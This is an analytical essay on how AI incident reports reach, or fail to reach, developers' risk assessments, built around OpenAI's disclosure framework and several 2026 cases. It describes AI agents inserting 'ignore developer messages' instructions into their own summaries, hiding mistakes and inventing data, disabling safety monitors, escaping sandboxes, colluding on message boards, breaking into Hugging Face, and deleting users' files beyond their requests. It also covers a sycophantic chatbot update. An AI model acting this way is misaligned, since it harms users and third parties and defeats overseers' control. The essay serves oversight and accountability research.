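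Staff put each case on one of three tracks, which Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes as follows:

- "ready for disclosure", for cases that need little more investigation, with a target of six business days;
- "minor investigation", for cases that need more technical review, with a target of twelve business days;
- "larger investigation", for complex cases, especially those involving third parties, with no fixed timetable.

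Varghese writes in *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* that OpenAI told reporters the July break-in at Hugging Face would have gone on the track for larger investigations. The framework therefore has no deadline for the kind of incident that outsiders most need to hear about. OpenAI says it may issue an initial notice before an investigation ends, but its security and legal obligations take precedence over that notice.

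Each incident report OpenAI publishes covers what happened, any harm, how the company discovered the behaviour and what it will do next, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. The company also plans to publish cases it has not yet explained or fixed. This removes a common reason for delay, since finding the cause of a model's behaviour can take months.

Only employees have the right to flag incidents, so a customer whose agent deletes her files would first have to persuade someone at OpenAI to take up her case. Staff also have wide discretion, since the framework doesn't require OpenAI to publish every unusual output. The company says it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, researchers and regulators.

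### The first six reports

The six reports OpenAI published with the framework all concern unreleased research models or training runs (Constantin, 2026, *Not solved*), so none describes a customer's experience with a released product. The dates below come from Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*, Fried and Sabin, and The Indian Express. A dash marks an unconfirmed date.

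| Behaviour | Event | Discovery | Delay to publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unreleased model in the Astra family added instructions to its own work summaries, including one to ignore developer messages | 18 July 2026 | 9 August 2026 | 38 days from discovery |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, wrote itself instructions to hide mistakes and invent missing data | – | – | – |
| An internal model used a leaked access key for an online service, then made up the earnings figures it could not find | 15 May 2026 | 25 May 2026 | 114 days from discovery |
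| Models uploaded files to public hosting sites to obtain a citation or an image search | October 2025 and January 2026 | – | About 11 and 8 months from the events |
| Models in separate training runs exchanged messages through an internal software store | – | – | – |
| Cooperating agents uploaded a workbook to a public site despite instructions to use only local files | April 2026 | – | About 5 months from the event |

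The summaries in the first two rows are condensed records that let a model continue a long task after it runs out of room for the full history. An instruction placed in a summary can affect the model's later work. OpenAI found 27 altered summaries in the Astra case, including one that described the model as "freed from the roles and identities that bind other chatbots".

The delays would have been shorter under the new targets. If an employee had flagged the altered summaries on the day they were discovered and OpenAI had chosen the twelve-day track, the report would have been due around 25 August, about three weeks before it appeared. But the targets only apply once an employee flags a case, so they would not have shortened the 22 days before anyone noticed. The October upload probably went unnoticed for longer. OpenAI says it observed all six cases in the preceding six months, which would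 mean it discovered that upload in mid-March at the earliest.

Two later cases suggest that publication has become faster. Two OpenAI agents disabled or removed safety monitoring during internal coding jobs on 3 and 6 October, and the company published its account on 20 October, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). That was twelve weekdays after the first incident and ten after the second. The comparison is somewhat biased in the framework's favor, because any October incident that needed a larger investigation might not have been published by then.

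OpenAI warns that the six reports are individual instances and don't show how often misalignment occurs. The number of reports also depends partly on how hard the company looks for misalignment. One report does include rates, with monitors detecting instructions to conceal mistakes or misaligned behaviour in 2.15% of the summaries they checked during the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 0.27% for GPT-6 Astra.

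This eightfold fall is more useful to a risk owner than the other descriptions, but Astra may have tried to conceal things less often, or it may have done so in ways that the monitors missed. OpenAI could check which by having people read a random sample of the summaries that the monitors passed as clean. The rates also come from training, so a risk owner can't use them directly to estimate what customers will experience.

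### Whether a report must change a rating

The framework does not appear to require anyone to revise a risk rating. It mainly covers which examples OpenAI will report, how disclosure works and what each report will contain. Investigators must consider whether to tell the public and any affected third party, but no step OpenAI has described requires them to tell the person who rates the model's risk or to ask whether the rating is still right.

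Agents in separate training runs read one another's messages and used them to improve their own answers. OpenAI recognises that this can give an agent more effective computing power than intended, and that it undermines the assumption that separate training and evaluation samples are independent. Suppose an evaluator runs an agent 100 times on a hacking task and it succeeds 40 times. If 30 of those successes relied on a solution that another copy had posted, the 40% doesn't measure what one agent can do alone. It could also understate what a group of agents could do if they were deliberately set up to share their work. Any score from a shared system of this kind should therefore be re-examined.

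OpenAI ranks some incidents by urgency, and its monitoring treats cases like the workbook upload as "P0", the highest priority. This ranking determines how quickly staff respond to an incident, but it isn't an estimate of how likely another one is. The company also repaired the faulty file setup that contributed to the upload, and later switched off live internet access during training.

The "materially undermined" clause in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* could provide the missing step. A published misalignment report would give outsiders reason to ask whether OpenAI had applied the clause.

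### What outside reviewers found

The Future of Life Institute's index, an outside review of companies, grades them on incidents separately from risk assessment. Its risk assessment grade depends on six indicators: dangerous-capability evaluations, the quality of elicitation, trials of how much a model helps people, independent review of safety evaluations, external testing before release, and bug bounties. Only bug bounties depend directly on reports from outsiders. The institute grades companies' handling of major safety incidents under "current harms", and their reporting of serious incidents to governments under "information sharing".

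A developer can therefore do well on risk assessment by running more tests, even if it learns nothing from incidents. OpenAI led this part of the index for its broader set of evaluations and varied external testing. It received a C+, as did Anthropic and Google DeepMind, while Meta received a D+ and xAI a D-. The seven reviewers based their grades on evidence collected up to 3 June 2026, before the Hugging Face break-in and OpenAI's new framework.

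Some of the index's criticisms concern what happens after a developer finds a problem. The index found no procedure at xAI connecting a breached threshold to a decision about deployment. It also recommended that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal deployment before using a model widely inside the company, rather than afterwards. But the reviewers worked from public documents and a company survey, so they could not follow a report through a developer's private files.

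Embedded assessments could get around this limit. In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators work inside the developer, usually in its offices, with access similar to an employee's. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, describe two early examples:

- In March 2026 one employee of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.
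- In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the Hugging Face break-in, with six days on site at OpenAI.

The OpenAI investigation had serious limits. The evaluators could not question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. There was so much material that they had to delegate a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

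Charnock and colleagues want future assessments to run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Evaluators could see agent logs and incident reports, interview staff, and check whether someone reviews the flags that monitors raise. The developer could redact sensitive passages but not findings that are merely embarrassing, and the evaluators would state whether a redaction affected their conclusions. A senior employee would be accountable for the developer's response, and serious unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body.

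Developers have reasons to hesitate before hosting embedded evaluators, who take up employees' time and may come across unrelated trade secrets or uncover misconduct that leads to lawsuits. Charnock and colleagues propose supervision, vetting and agreed rules on publication, which limit these problems but don't remove them. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have nevertheless committed to hosting embedded evaluators.

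The work has continued since the two pilots. On 22 October METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood found new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal monitoring. Two days earlier it had published a review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report, which explained Anthropic's higher rating. Such a review can test whether a risk report's reasoning holds up, but the reviewers would also need the incident log to find out whether the developer left out relevant incidents.

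The proposal by Charnock and colleagues would give embedded evaluators that access, but it focuses on developers' internal use of AI. An evaluator who kept to that scope would examine the company's own agents and monitors, and could finish without reading customers' support tickets.

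## Cases in which reports did not reach the assessment

The public record contains enough dates to reconstruct three cases at OpenAI in some detail. In 2025, a chatbot flattered its users. In two cases in 2026, agents got around the limits on their training and testing environments. Each time, someone at the company apparently saw a sign of trouble before OpenAI changed a decision or told the public.

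### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please users at the expense of accuracy or the users' own interests. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks before launch. Staff ran offline evaluations, which are tests on prepared questions, in areas including coding, general chat and personality. They also ran safety evaluations, mostly about malicious users. Experienced employees talked to the model at length in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Finally, in an A/B test, a small number of customers tried the new version and staff looked at their ratings, preferences and usage.

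The offline evaluations generally looked good, and customers in the A/B test seemed to like the model. However, some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and its researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but the launch process included no test for sycophancy.

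OpenAI chose favourable numbers over a few people's impressions and launched the update, a decision it described as "the wrong call" in its post-mortem of 2 May. Staff spent the next two days monitoring early use and user feedback, and by Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as intended. They changed its standing instructions late that night. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

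The testers' concern did reach the people who decided on the launch, so it comes close to "weighed" on the four-part scale. OpenAI launched anyway, partly because the concern had no risk entry of its own. If OpenAI had kept a sycophancy score, a vague impression that something was off could have led someone to check that score.

The A/B result was also weaker evidence than it looked. The update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes that user feedback probably made the model more agreeable. OpenAI's A/B tests count the same kind of rating. A model trained to earn approval will tend to do well on a test that counts approval, even if some of that approval comes from flattery. The expert testers' impressions were less exposed to this bias, which was a reason to give them more weight.

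The significance of the testers' unease is easier to see afterwards. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, says there are on the order of hundreds of signals to check before a release, that weird models are common during development, and that relying on qualitative judgement feels risky. If testers had also felt uneasy before ten earlier releases that turned out fine, launching would have been reasonable. OpenAI doesn't say in the post-mortem how often its testers had raised false alarms. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* is harsher and treats the missing sycophancy test and the testers' comments as signs that OpenAI released the update prematurely.

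OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, and problems with reliability or personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy. A tester who raises a similar concern should now have more influence over the launch decision, although someone still has to decide how much concern is enough to stop a release.

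### The wiki incident

In 2026 OpenAI's agents turned DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers, into a message board. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The dates below come from SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) and Seetharaman and Satter's Reuters article, *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*.

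- **24 May:** an agent makes the first successful edit.
- **June:** a moderator notices the traffic and starts deleting pages, and the agents create backup pages.
- **21 June:** visitors from OpenAI's own network in San Francisco first appear, browsing the site as a person would.
- **22 June:** the editing stops.
- **Late August:** outside researchers, led by a group called the Nightingale Collective, find the pages while searching the internet for unauthorised activity by agents.
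- **4 September:** the researchers publish their report.
- **5 September:** OpenAI acknowledges that it had not publicly disclosed the episode.

The researchers counted roughly 17,000 posts on the wiki under more than 3,700 names. The agents had shared answers to timed tasks, along with ways around the restrictions on their environments.

It is not clear exactly when OpenAI found out about the episode. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that officials had learned of it weeks before the report came out and kept quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face break-in. Visits from OpenAI's network suggest that somebody there was looking at the wiki in June, 75 days before the researchers published. The editing stopped a day later, so that person may have had the agents shut down, but the timing is the only evidence for this. Gizmodo asked OpenAI to confirm that it had known before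 Reuters got in touch, but had received no answer when it published *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard for Revealing AI Alignment*.

OpenAI explained that it had historically treated misalignment as a research question, to cover in research publications and system cards. It saw the wiki activity as another example of behaviour it had already described in research on its internal coding agents and in its safety notes for GPT-5.6. The Hugging Face break-in, by contrast, compromised the security of two companies, so OpenAI handled it through its ordinary security incident process.

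This plausibly explains how the episode stayed out of public view, but it also shows what a risk assessment can leave out when it describes only types of behaviour. If a system card said that agents sometimes communicate without permission, a reader would not learn that agents had done so for four weeks on a stranger's website, or that they had made backups when the moderator deleted their pages. Those facts are relevant to how persistent the behaviour is and who it might harm. OpenAI later accepted the distinction, writing that it needed standards for sharing "misalignment incidents, not just misalignment properties of our models".

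Another possible explanation is internal resistance. Four people told Reuters that some OpenAI investigators had wanted to look more closely at a broader pattern of such activity, but met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. OpenAI's spokesperson said that claims that the legal team had discouraged investigation were false, and that the wiki activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and would not have belonged in a report on that incident. The denial doesn't address the other colleagues. Outsiders can't settle the question because the only evidence is the accounts of anonymous sources and a company statement.

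It is also unclear which authorities OpenAI told. Fortune (2026) reports that Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, asked whether the company had deliberately stonewalled Congress while answering the EU. The EU's rules would not clearly have required OpenAI to report the incident. The Next Web points out that a dormant wiki full of agents' posts does not fit cleanly into any of the rules' incident categories.

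The AI Incident Database now lists the episode as *Incident 1668* and includes OpenAI's objection to the word "hacking". Fortune (2026) reported on 9 September that independent researchers had found multiple other websites where agents, seemingly OpenAI's, had posted messages or shared data without authorisation. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers continuing the search. OpenAI may have already known about some of these sites, but the public learned of them from people with no access to its logs.

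### The Hugging Face break-in

The break-in of July 2026 is the best documented of the three cases, and OpenAI had several earlier chances to act. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. They were supposed to work separately and without internet access. The table draws on OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the longer technical report OpenAI published the same day.

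| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | Who noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left a first message for other agents in an internal software store | Nobody, as far as OpenAI reports | The store gradually became a message board |
| About 26 May | Reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access | The leaders who later handled the July incident did not grasp the significance |
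| 27 June | Probed OpenAI's internal research network | A monitoring tool alerted responders, who traced the activity to ExploitGym and the message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the software store until it failed | Responders found that agents had gained administrator access | OpenAI opened a security incident, took the store offline and fixed several weaknesses |
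| 7–8 July | Regained internet access and rebuilt the message board | Nobody, as far as OpenAI reports | Cybersecurity evaluations had resumed on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face | Hugging Face contained the attack and disclosed it on 16 July |
| 19 July | Gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters | An OpenAI monitoring tool | OpenAI began stopping the evaluation, linked it to Hugging Face on 20 July and told the public on 21 July |

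By 27 June, responders knew that agents were using the software store to exchange messages and knew which evaluation the agents came from. Eight days later, the leaders dealing with the outage did not know that this message board existed or why the agents' communication mattered. They therefore handled the problem as a security fault, closed the routes the agents had used, and let the evaluations restart. Four days after the restart, the agents were inside Hugging Face.

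The repair was a poor response to agents that had spent weeks looking for ways out and could be expected to look for another, though it was a reasonable way to fix a broken server. A risk owner who knew about the message board would have had reason to raise the estimated likelihood of an escape before anyone restarted the tests.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the technical report as showing that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI largely concedes this. It describes weaknesses in how it escalated and responded to early signs of misalignment, and accepts that, with hindsight, some should have triggered an earlier response. But the timeline in its shorter post does not include the alert of 27 June, which appears in the technical report. This alert is arguably the most damaging item because people investigated,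 understood much of what was happening and let the run continue.

Another warning looked like a flaw in the test. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had answered correctly before the incident. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident were among these 198. Some tasks were impossible because the weakness the agent was meant to exploit wasn't exploitable. An engineer who noticed the unsolved tasks would probably have reported a possible benchmark flaw, and nobody had an obvious reason to send that report to a safety team.

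OpenAI also did not run its automated monitors on these evaluations, although it used them elsewhere to check models' written reasoning for signs of misalignment. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be somewhat generous, because OpenAI improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident.

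### What the outside investigation could check

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) confirms that roughly 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Many recognised that it was outside the scope of their assigned tasks and joined anyway.

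The investigation provides much less information about why OpenAI's staff missed the warnings. It focused mostly on 7 to 13 July, and its terms excluded the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation process and its planned repairs. The account of who saw what in May and June therefore comes from OpenAI itself. It is fairly credible because it reflects badly on the company, but nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed that it is complete.

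METR depends on good relations with developers, and its investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after a serious incident. They write that this affected some judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

The public account also changed over time. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, and announced it without knowing who was responsible. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), it had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but could not identify the model behind them. On 21 July OpenAI identified the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. It later added that agents had made limited use of four accounts on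 outside services, and that Astra, its next model, was not involved. Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that such revisions are not a failure of public reporting if they are dated, because readers can then see what each organisation knew at the time.

According to the August technical report, on 19 July a different internal model from the same family as Astra used material left behind by earlier agents to regain administrator access to OpenAI's software store. Its later training differed from Astra's, and later training shapes much of a model's behaviour, so the event doesn't show that Astra would do the same. But someone rating Astra's risk would want to know about it, and could have missed it if they had read only the statement that Astra had no part in the incident.

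Experts and OpenAI differ on how much the break-in should affect a rating. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that AI safety experts read it as a sign that OpenAI's models had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity capability. OpenAI points out that the agents ran without the safeguards that customers' versions have. In a test OpenAI built to measure how often models compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's ordinary software and instructions in place.

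The hundredfold difference is a good reason not to apply the rate seen in July directly to ChatGPT, but the incident is still relevant. Safer instructions make a model less likely to attack, but they don't reduce its capability. OpenAI's staff had also been running the models without those instructions, so the incident is direct evidence about the risk of internal use.

### How reports get left out

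These cases suggest eight ways an incident can fail to influence an assessment. The table separates what the record documents from what it only makes plausible.

| Why the report has no effect | Closest evidence | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody detects the event | Hugging Face discovered the break-in before OpenAI did | Documented |
| No channel takes it to the right person | Observations in May and June did not inform the leaders handling the July outage | Documented by OpenAI |
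| It fits no category | OpenAI treated the wiki activity as research | Documented by OpenAI |
| It falls below a threshold | On-call staff let the run of 27 June continue | Partly inferred |
| The assessment is already closed | The main model in the break-in was never meant for release | Inferred |
| Qualitative concern loses to numbers | OpenAI launched the GPT-4o update over testers' unease | Documented by OpenAI |
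| There are too many cases to review | Press reports of tens of thousands of cases | Inferred |
| Disclosure is costly | Anonymous accounts of resistance to a wider investigation | Disputed |

An incident has to be detected before it can be reported, and the known cases probably make detection look more reliable than it is. OpenAI disclosed in July that some models had escaped their restricted environments, largely to report that they had finished a task. thezvi notes that models might also escape for other reasons without anyone finding out. AI systems that reviewed ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI found some misaligned behaviour that the users apparently could not perceive, so user complaints would not capture it.

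In May and June, the people who noticed the agents did not get the information to those who needed it, so better detection alone would not have been enough. OpenAI now plans clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond and who can stop a run. Responders to the most serious alerts are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This reverses the default of 27 June, when the run continued unless someone decided it had to stop.

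Outsiders may have an even harder time finding out how to report an incident. The wiki's moderator saw the agents' posts in June, more than two months before the public did, and about half the agents had names that suggested a link to OpenAI. SiliconANGLE reports that the moderator deleted pages, as do Seetharaman and Satter, but neither account mentions an attempt to contact the company. The moderator may not have known whom to tell, or may just have wanted to clean up the site.

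An incident's category determines who receives the report. OpenAI's technical report acknowledges that agents' behaviour does not always fit traditional safety or security categories, and that recognising it may take experts from several teams. OpenAI recognised no security breach in the agents' activity on the wiki, so the security process did not take over. Once staff had classed the activity as a familiar kind of misalignment, they had little reason to treat it as new information.

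Thresholds have a similar effect, although the cases provide less evidence about them. OpenAI doesn't explain what standard the on-call staff applied on 27 June. In September it disclosed that its agents had interacted in unanticipated ways with several US government websites, including two belonging to the Securities and Exchange Commission, but it did not consider any of these actions breaches. A log limited to breaches would omit them. OpenAI published them anyway, which suggests that it was using a lower threshold by then.

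No assessor in the three cases rejected a report because a system card was already finished. The inference rests on the main model in the Hugging Face break-in, an internal prototype that probably had no card for the May and June observations to change. OpenAI has since said it will run alignment evaluations on models it uses only internally, which would help fill this gap.

### The tens of thousands of cases

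In late September 2026, Mother Jones relayed an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which advanced models had bypassed monitors and guardrails. According to Axios's unnamed sources, most of the results were not public and were not known to have caused tangible harm. The developers had set up many of these incidents in internal safety tests.

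The figure is hard to interpret without knowing what counts as one incident. The Hugging Face break-in could be counted as one incident, 1,200 agent runs or 70,000 messages. The count also depends on how many tests the developers run. It is therefore a poor measure of danger, and comparing it with the few dozen cases that developers have published would be misleading.

If a developer has 30,000 cases and a person needs 20 minutes to read each one, reading them all would take 10,000 hours, or more than five people working full time for a year, before anyone investigates a cause. Developers will have to rely on automated sorting, and a system built around known problems could give a new one low priority.

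However, there is no direct evidence that volume has caused an omission. People read the alert of 27 June and traced it to the right evaluation, but they misjudged what to do next. Hiring more reviewers would not have prevented this unless one of them had the authority to stop the run and was willing to use it.

### The cost of disclosure

Taking a report seriously can also disrupt an organisation's work. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused some training, moved staff to safety and security work and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It describes the cost and the delays to its research as significant. A manager who expects consequences like these has a motive to describe an early warning as minor.

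A motive doesn't establish that anyone acted on it. In the GPT-4o case, OpenAI published an unflattering account within a week, and after the Hugging Face break-in it invited outside investigators and gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. The wiki case is less reassuring because the company stayed silent until others published. CNA reports that OpenAI also acknowledged an intrusion into RubyGems, a repository of software packages, only after third parties had made it public. We would expect this pattern if disclosure were harmful to the company, but also if the company had no rule on what to disclose, which is OpenAI's own explanation.

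Wei and Heim describe incident reporting systems along seven dimensions, one of which is whether reporters can remain anonymous. The three cases provide almost no evidence on this point. Employees spoke to Reuters anonymously, so some presumably feared the consequences of talking to the press, but the record contains no example of an employee withholding an internal report out of fear. Such withholding may be a ninth way in which reports get lost, and it would be particularly hard to see from outside.

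### Why the cases don't give a rate

Case reports can show that omissions happen and how, but not how common they are. If three serious reports fail to reach a developer's risk assessments in a year, they could be three of ten that it received (30%) or three of 1,000 (0.3%). The public would see the same three scandals either way, because a report that reaches the right person and leads to a changed rating rarely makes the news.

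The selection is skewed in other ways too. All three cases come from OpenAI, which may reflect worse practice, more agents, more public scrutiny or a greater willingness to publish post-mortems. They became public because many users noticed, another company was attacked or researchers found posts on an open website. Omissions that leave no public trace, such as a forgotten support ticket about deleted files, are unlikely to be included.

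According to The Decoder, METR thinks an investigation should establish, among other things, which models were involved, which safeguards were active, whether specific training caused the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. Future investigations could also find out who received each earlier alert or staff report about the same behaviour. Estimating how often reports fail to reach the assessment would still require an audit of a random sample from the whole incident log, including reports that never led to a public incident.

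## What users and outside researchers report, and where it goes

A customer's report can affect a risk rating only if the customer finds a channel that accepts it. AI developers run feedback buttons, support desks, safety forms and bug bounties, and outside bodies have their own forms. Many of the researchers consulted for *FLARE-AI* did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels.

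### What each channel accepts

*FLARE-AI* compares twelve reporting systems, and the table shows seven of them. CERT is a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the repair of software flaws, and MITRE is a US non-profit research organisation.

| Channel | Accepts | Fields on the form | Anonymous reports | Coordinates with other bodies | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
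| OpenAI content form | Safety incidents | 12–15 | No | No | No |
| OpenAI bug bounty | Vulnerabilities | 7 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic disclosure programme | Vulnerabilities | 9–20 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google AI bug bounty | Vulnerabilities | 10–12 | No | Yes | Yes |
| CERT | Vulnerabilities | 23–29 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| MITRE ATLAS | All incidents | 53 | No | Yes | No |
| AI Incident Database | Hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents | 19 | Yes | No | Yes |

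OpenAI's content form is the more natural place to report something a model did, but it offers neither coordination nor public disclosure. The company's bug bounty offers both, but only for security vulnerabilities.

OpenAI draws the same line in its rules on CVE numbers, which identify individual software vulnerabilities in a public catalogue. Under its November 2025 policy (OpenAI, 2025), the company assigns these numbers to technical weaknesses that could compromise its systems, software or data. The policy excludes reports about jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards), hallucinations and other model behaviour, and directs those reports to unnamed "dedicated channels". OpenAI aims to acknowledge vulnerability reports within three business days and keeps them confidential while it works on a fix. The policy sets no acknowledgement target for reports about behaviour.

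This division has some logic. A flaw in code usually has a definite fix, and early publication can help attackers, whereas a model's behaviour varies between runs and may have no single fix. But an agent that deletes a user's documents doesn't fit well on either side, because no attacker was involved and the output wasn't offensive or illegal content. The user will probably write to customer support.

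Some reports get through informally. In March 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders received a wave of emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them in a way no person ever had. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, reports that Altman forwarded the emails to a few lieutenants, and that OpenAI's chief strategy officer later said this had alerted the company to the new behaviour. This worked because the emails were unusual and a senior person read them, conditions that are hard to rely on when a product has hundreds of millions of users.

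### When GPT-5.6 deleted users' files

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July 2026. Within a week, three developers had complained in public that its flagship version, Sol, had destroyed their data. Ticong (2026), in *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*, describes what each reported:

- Matt Shumer, a technology investor, lost almost all the files on his Mac when the agent ran a command that deletes files permanently. He had given it full access to the computer.
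- Bruno Lemos, a software engineer, lost the contents of a live database. His screenshot shows the model stating that it had "mistakenly ran destructive integration tests".
- Joey Kudish said that the model finished his task and then began a cleanup he hadn't requested. It passed a wrong or incomplete path to a second agent, which started deleting files from his home folder. He recovered them from backups.

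OpenAI had warned of this kind of behaviour in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), dated the day of the release. In tests on coding tasks, OpenAI had found that the new models went beyond the user's intent more often than GPT-5.5. Ticong describes a case from OpenAI's internal use in which a user approved the removal of three named virtual machines (simulated computers). The agent couldn't find them, so it deleted three others. In OpenAI's simulations of real use, Sol also took more "severity level 3" actions than GPT-5.5, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI confirmă că GPT-5.6 a șters fișiere fără autorizare*. This level covers actions that users would neither expect nor accept, such as deleting data without approval.

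Thibault Sottiaux, who leads engineering on OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, explained the deletions after the company investigated "a handful of reports" (quoted in Willison, 2026). He said they most commonly happened when users gave the agent full access without a sandbox, which confines an agent to part of the computer, and without "auto review", which checks for and rejects risky actions. The model tried to redefine $HOME, the setting that holds the location of a user's personal folder, to point to a temporary folder. It then deleted the personal folder by mistake.

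Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* reports that OpenAI planned to update the model's standing instructions, guide more users towards safer permission settings and add safeguards to the software around the model. Sottiaux also promised a detailed post-mortem. By 20 August OpenAI had patched the fault, according to Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026).

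OpenAI already knew that the model sometimes overstepped, but the users' reports added details that the system card lacked. They helped engineers find a particular mistake that occurred under particular settings and that they could fix, and they showed how much a user could lose. Because OpenAI investigated the reports, they got well beyond "recorded" on the four-part scale. However, OpenAI announced only product changes and did not announce a change to any risk rating.

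The explanation also covers only part of what users reported. Lemos lost his database to a set of tests, so a repair to the handling of $HOME would probably not have saved it. Similar complaints exist from before and after July:

- On OpenAI's own forum, in *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a user of the earlier GPT-5.4 asked for unneeded files to be removed from a project folder and reported losing 700 gigabytes from across the drive.
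- Anthropic's coding agent deleted most of a user's Mac in December 2025. Willison (2025) quotes Claude's own diagnosis, which was that the command had included the entire home folder.
- A later bug report by lasertiger, in *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, blames GPT-6 Sol for more than $10,000 in costs.

These accounts are unverified, and their causes may differ. Still, a risk owner who had read the first two before July would have had good reason to test the new model for deletions outside the project folder. Reading only the July explanation might have led the owner to close the entry too early.

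### What a report needs for its cause to be found

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) sort the causes of agent incidents into three groups in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*. System factors come from how the developer built the agent, including its training, standing instructions and surrounding software. Contextual factors come from the particular use, such as an ambiguous request or a tool with too much access. Cognitive errors are observable faults in the agent's behaviour, in which it misses an input, misreads it, chooses badly or carries out an action wrongly. They use this last term without assuming that agents think as people do.

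One incident can involve all three kinds of cause. In the July deletions, removing the wrong folder was an error in carrying out an action, and the missing sandbox was a contextual factor. The model's tendency to keep going was a system factor, and The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports that instructions to be especially persistent made this tendency worse. Each cause suggests a different fix, so an engineer can learn little about what to change from a report that mentions only the lost files.

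The first six rows of the table below draw on Ezell and colleagues' recommendations. The last two are additions that a risk owner would need in order to fill in the impact and likelihood columns.

| Information | Who usually has it | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| The exact request | User and developer | Whether the agent exceeded its instructions |
| Commands the agent ran, and what came back | User and developer | Which action did the damage |
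| Exact model and software version | User and developer | Whether several reports concern the same system |
| Tools, permissions and sandbox settings | Mainly the user | Which controls were off |
| The model's written reasoning | Developer | Whether it misread a path or ignored a limit |
| Record of recent changes to the model and software | Developer | Whether an update introduced the fault |
| What the user lost and recovered | User | Impact |
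| Number of comparable sessions without trouble | Developer | Likelihood |

Developers consulted for *FLARE-AI* wanted to know the model, its version, the user's location and how the user reached the model (through a website, say, or another company's product), but most forms collect only the model's name. OpenAI's public bug form for Codex collects more. The GPT-6 Sol report, for example, gives the software version, subscription, model and operating system. That is enough to group it with similar cases, though an investigator would still need the log to find out what went wrong.

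Logs may also be unavailable. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, or up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage rules, and some customers had agreements under which developers stored nothing. A user who took six weeks to complain could therefore find the best evidence deleted. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for an initial period, and longer when a case needs investigation or the agent works in a risky setting, such as handling money. Because this conflicts with users' interest in privacy, they also suggest that the report include an edited log and that investigators request the full one only when they need it.

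Users who send feedback to OpenAI can attach a conversation ID, which lets staff find the log without making the user describe everything. A public database can't use the ID this way, because only OpenAI has the log.

### Sending one report to everyone affected

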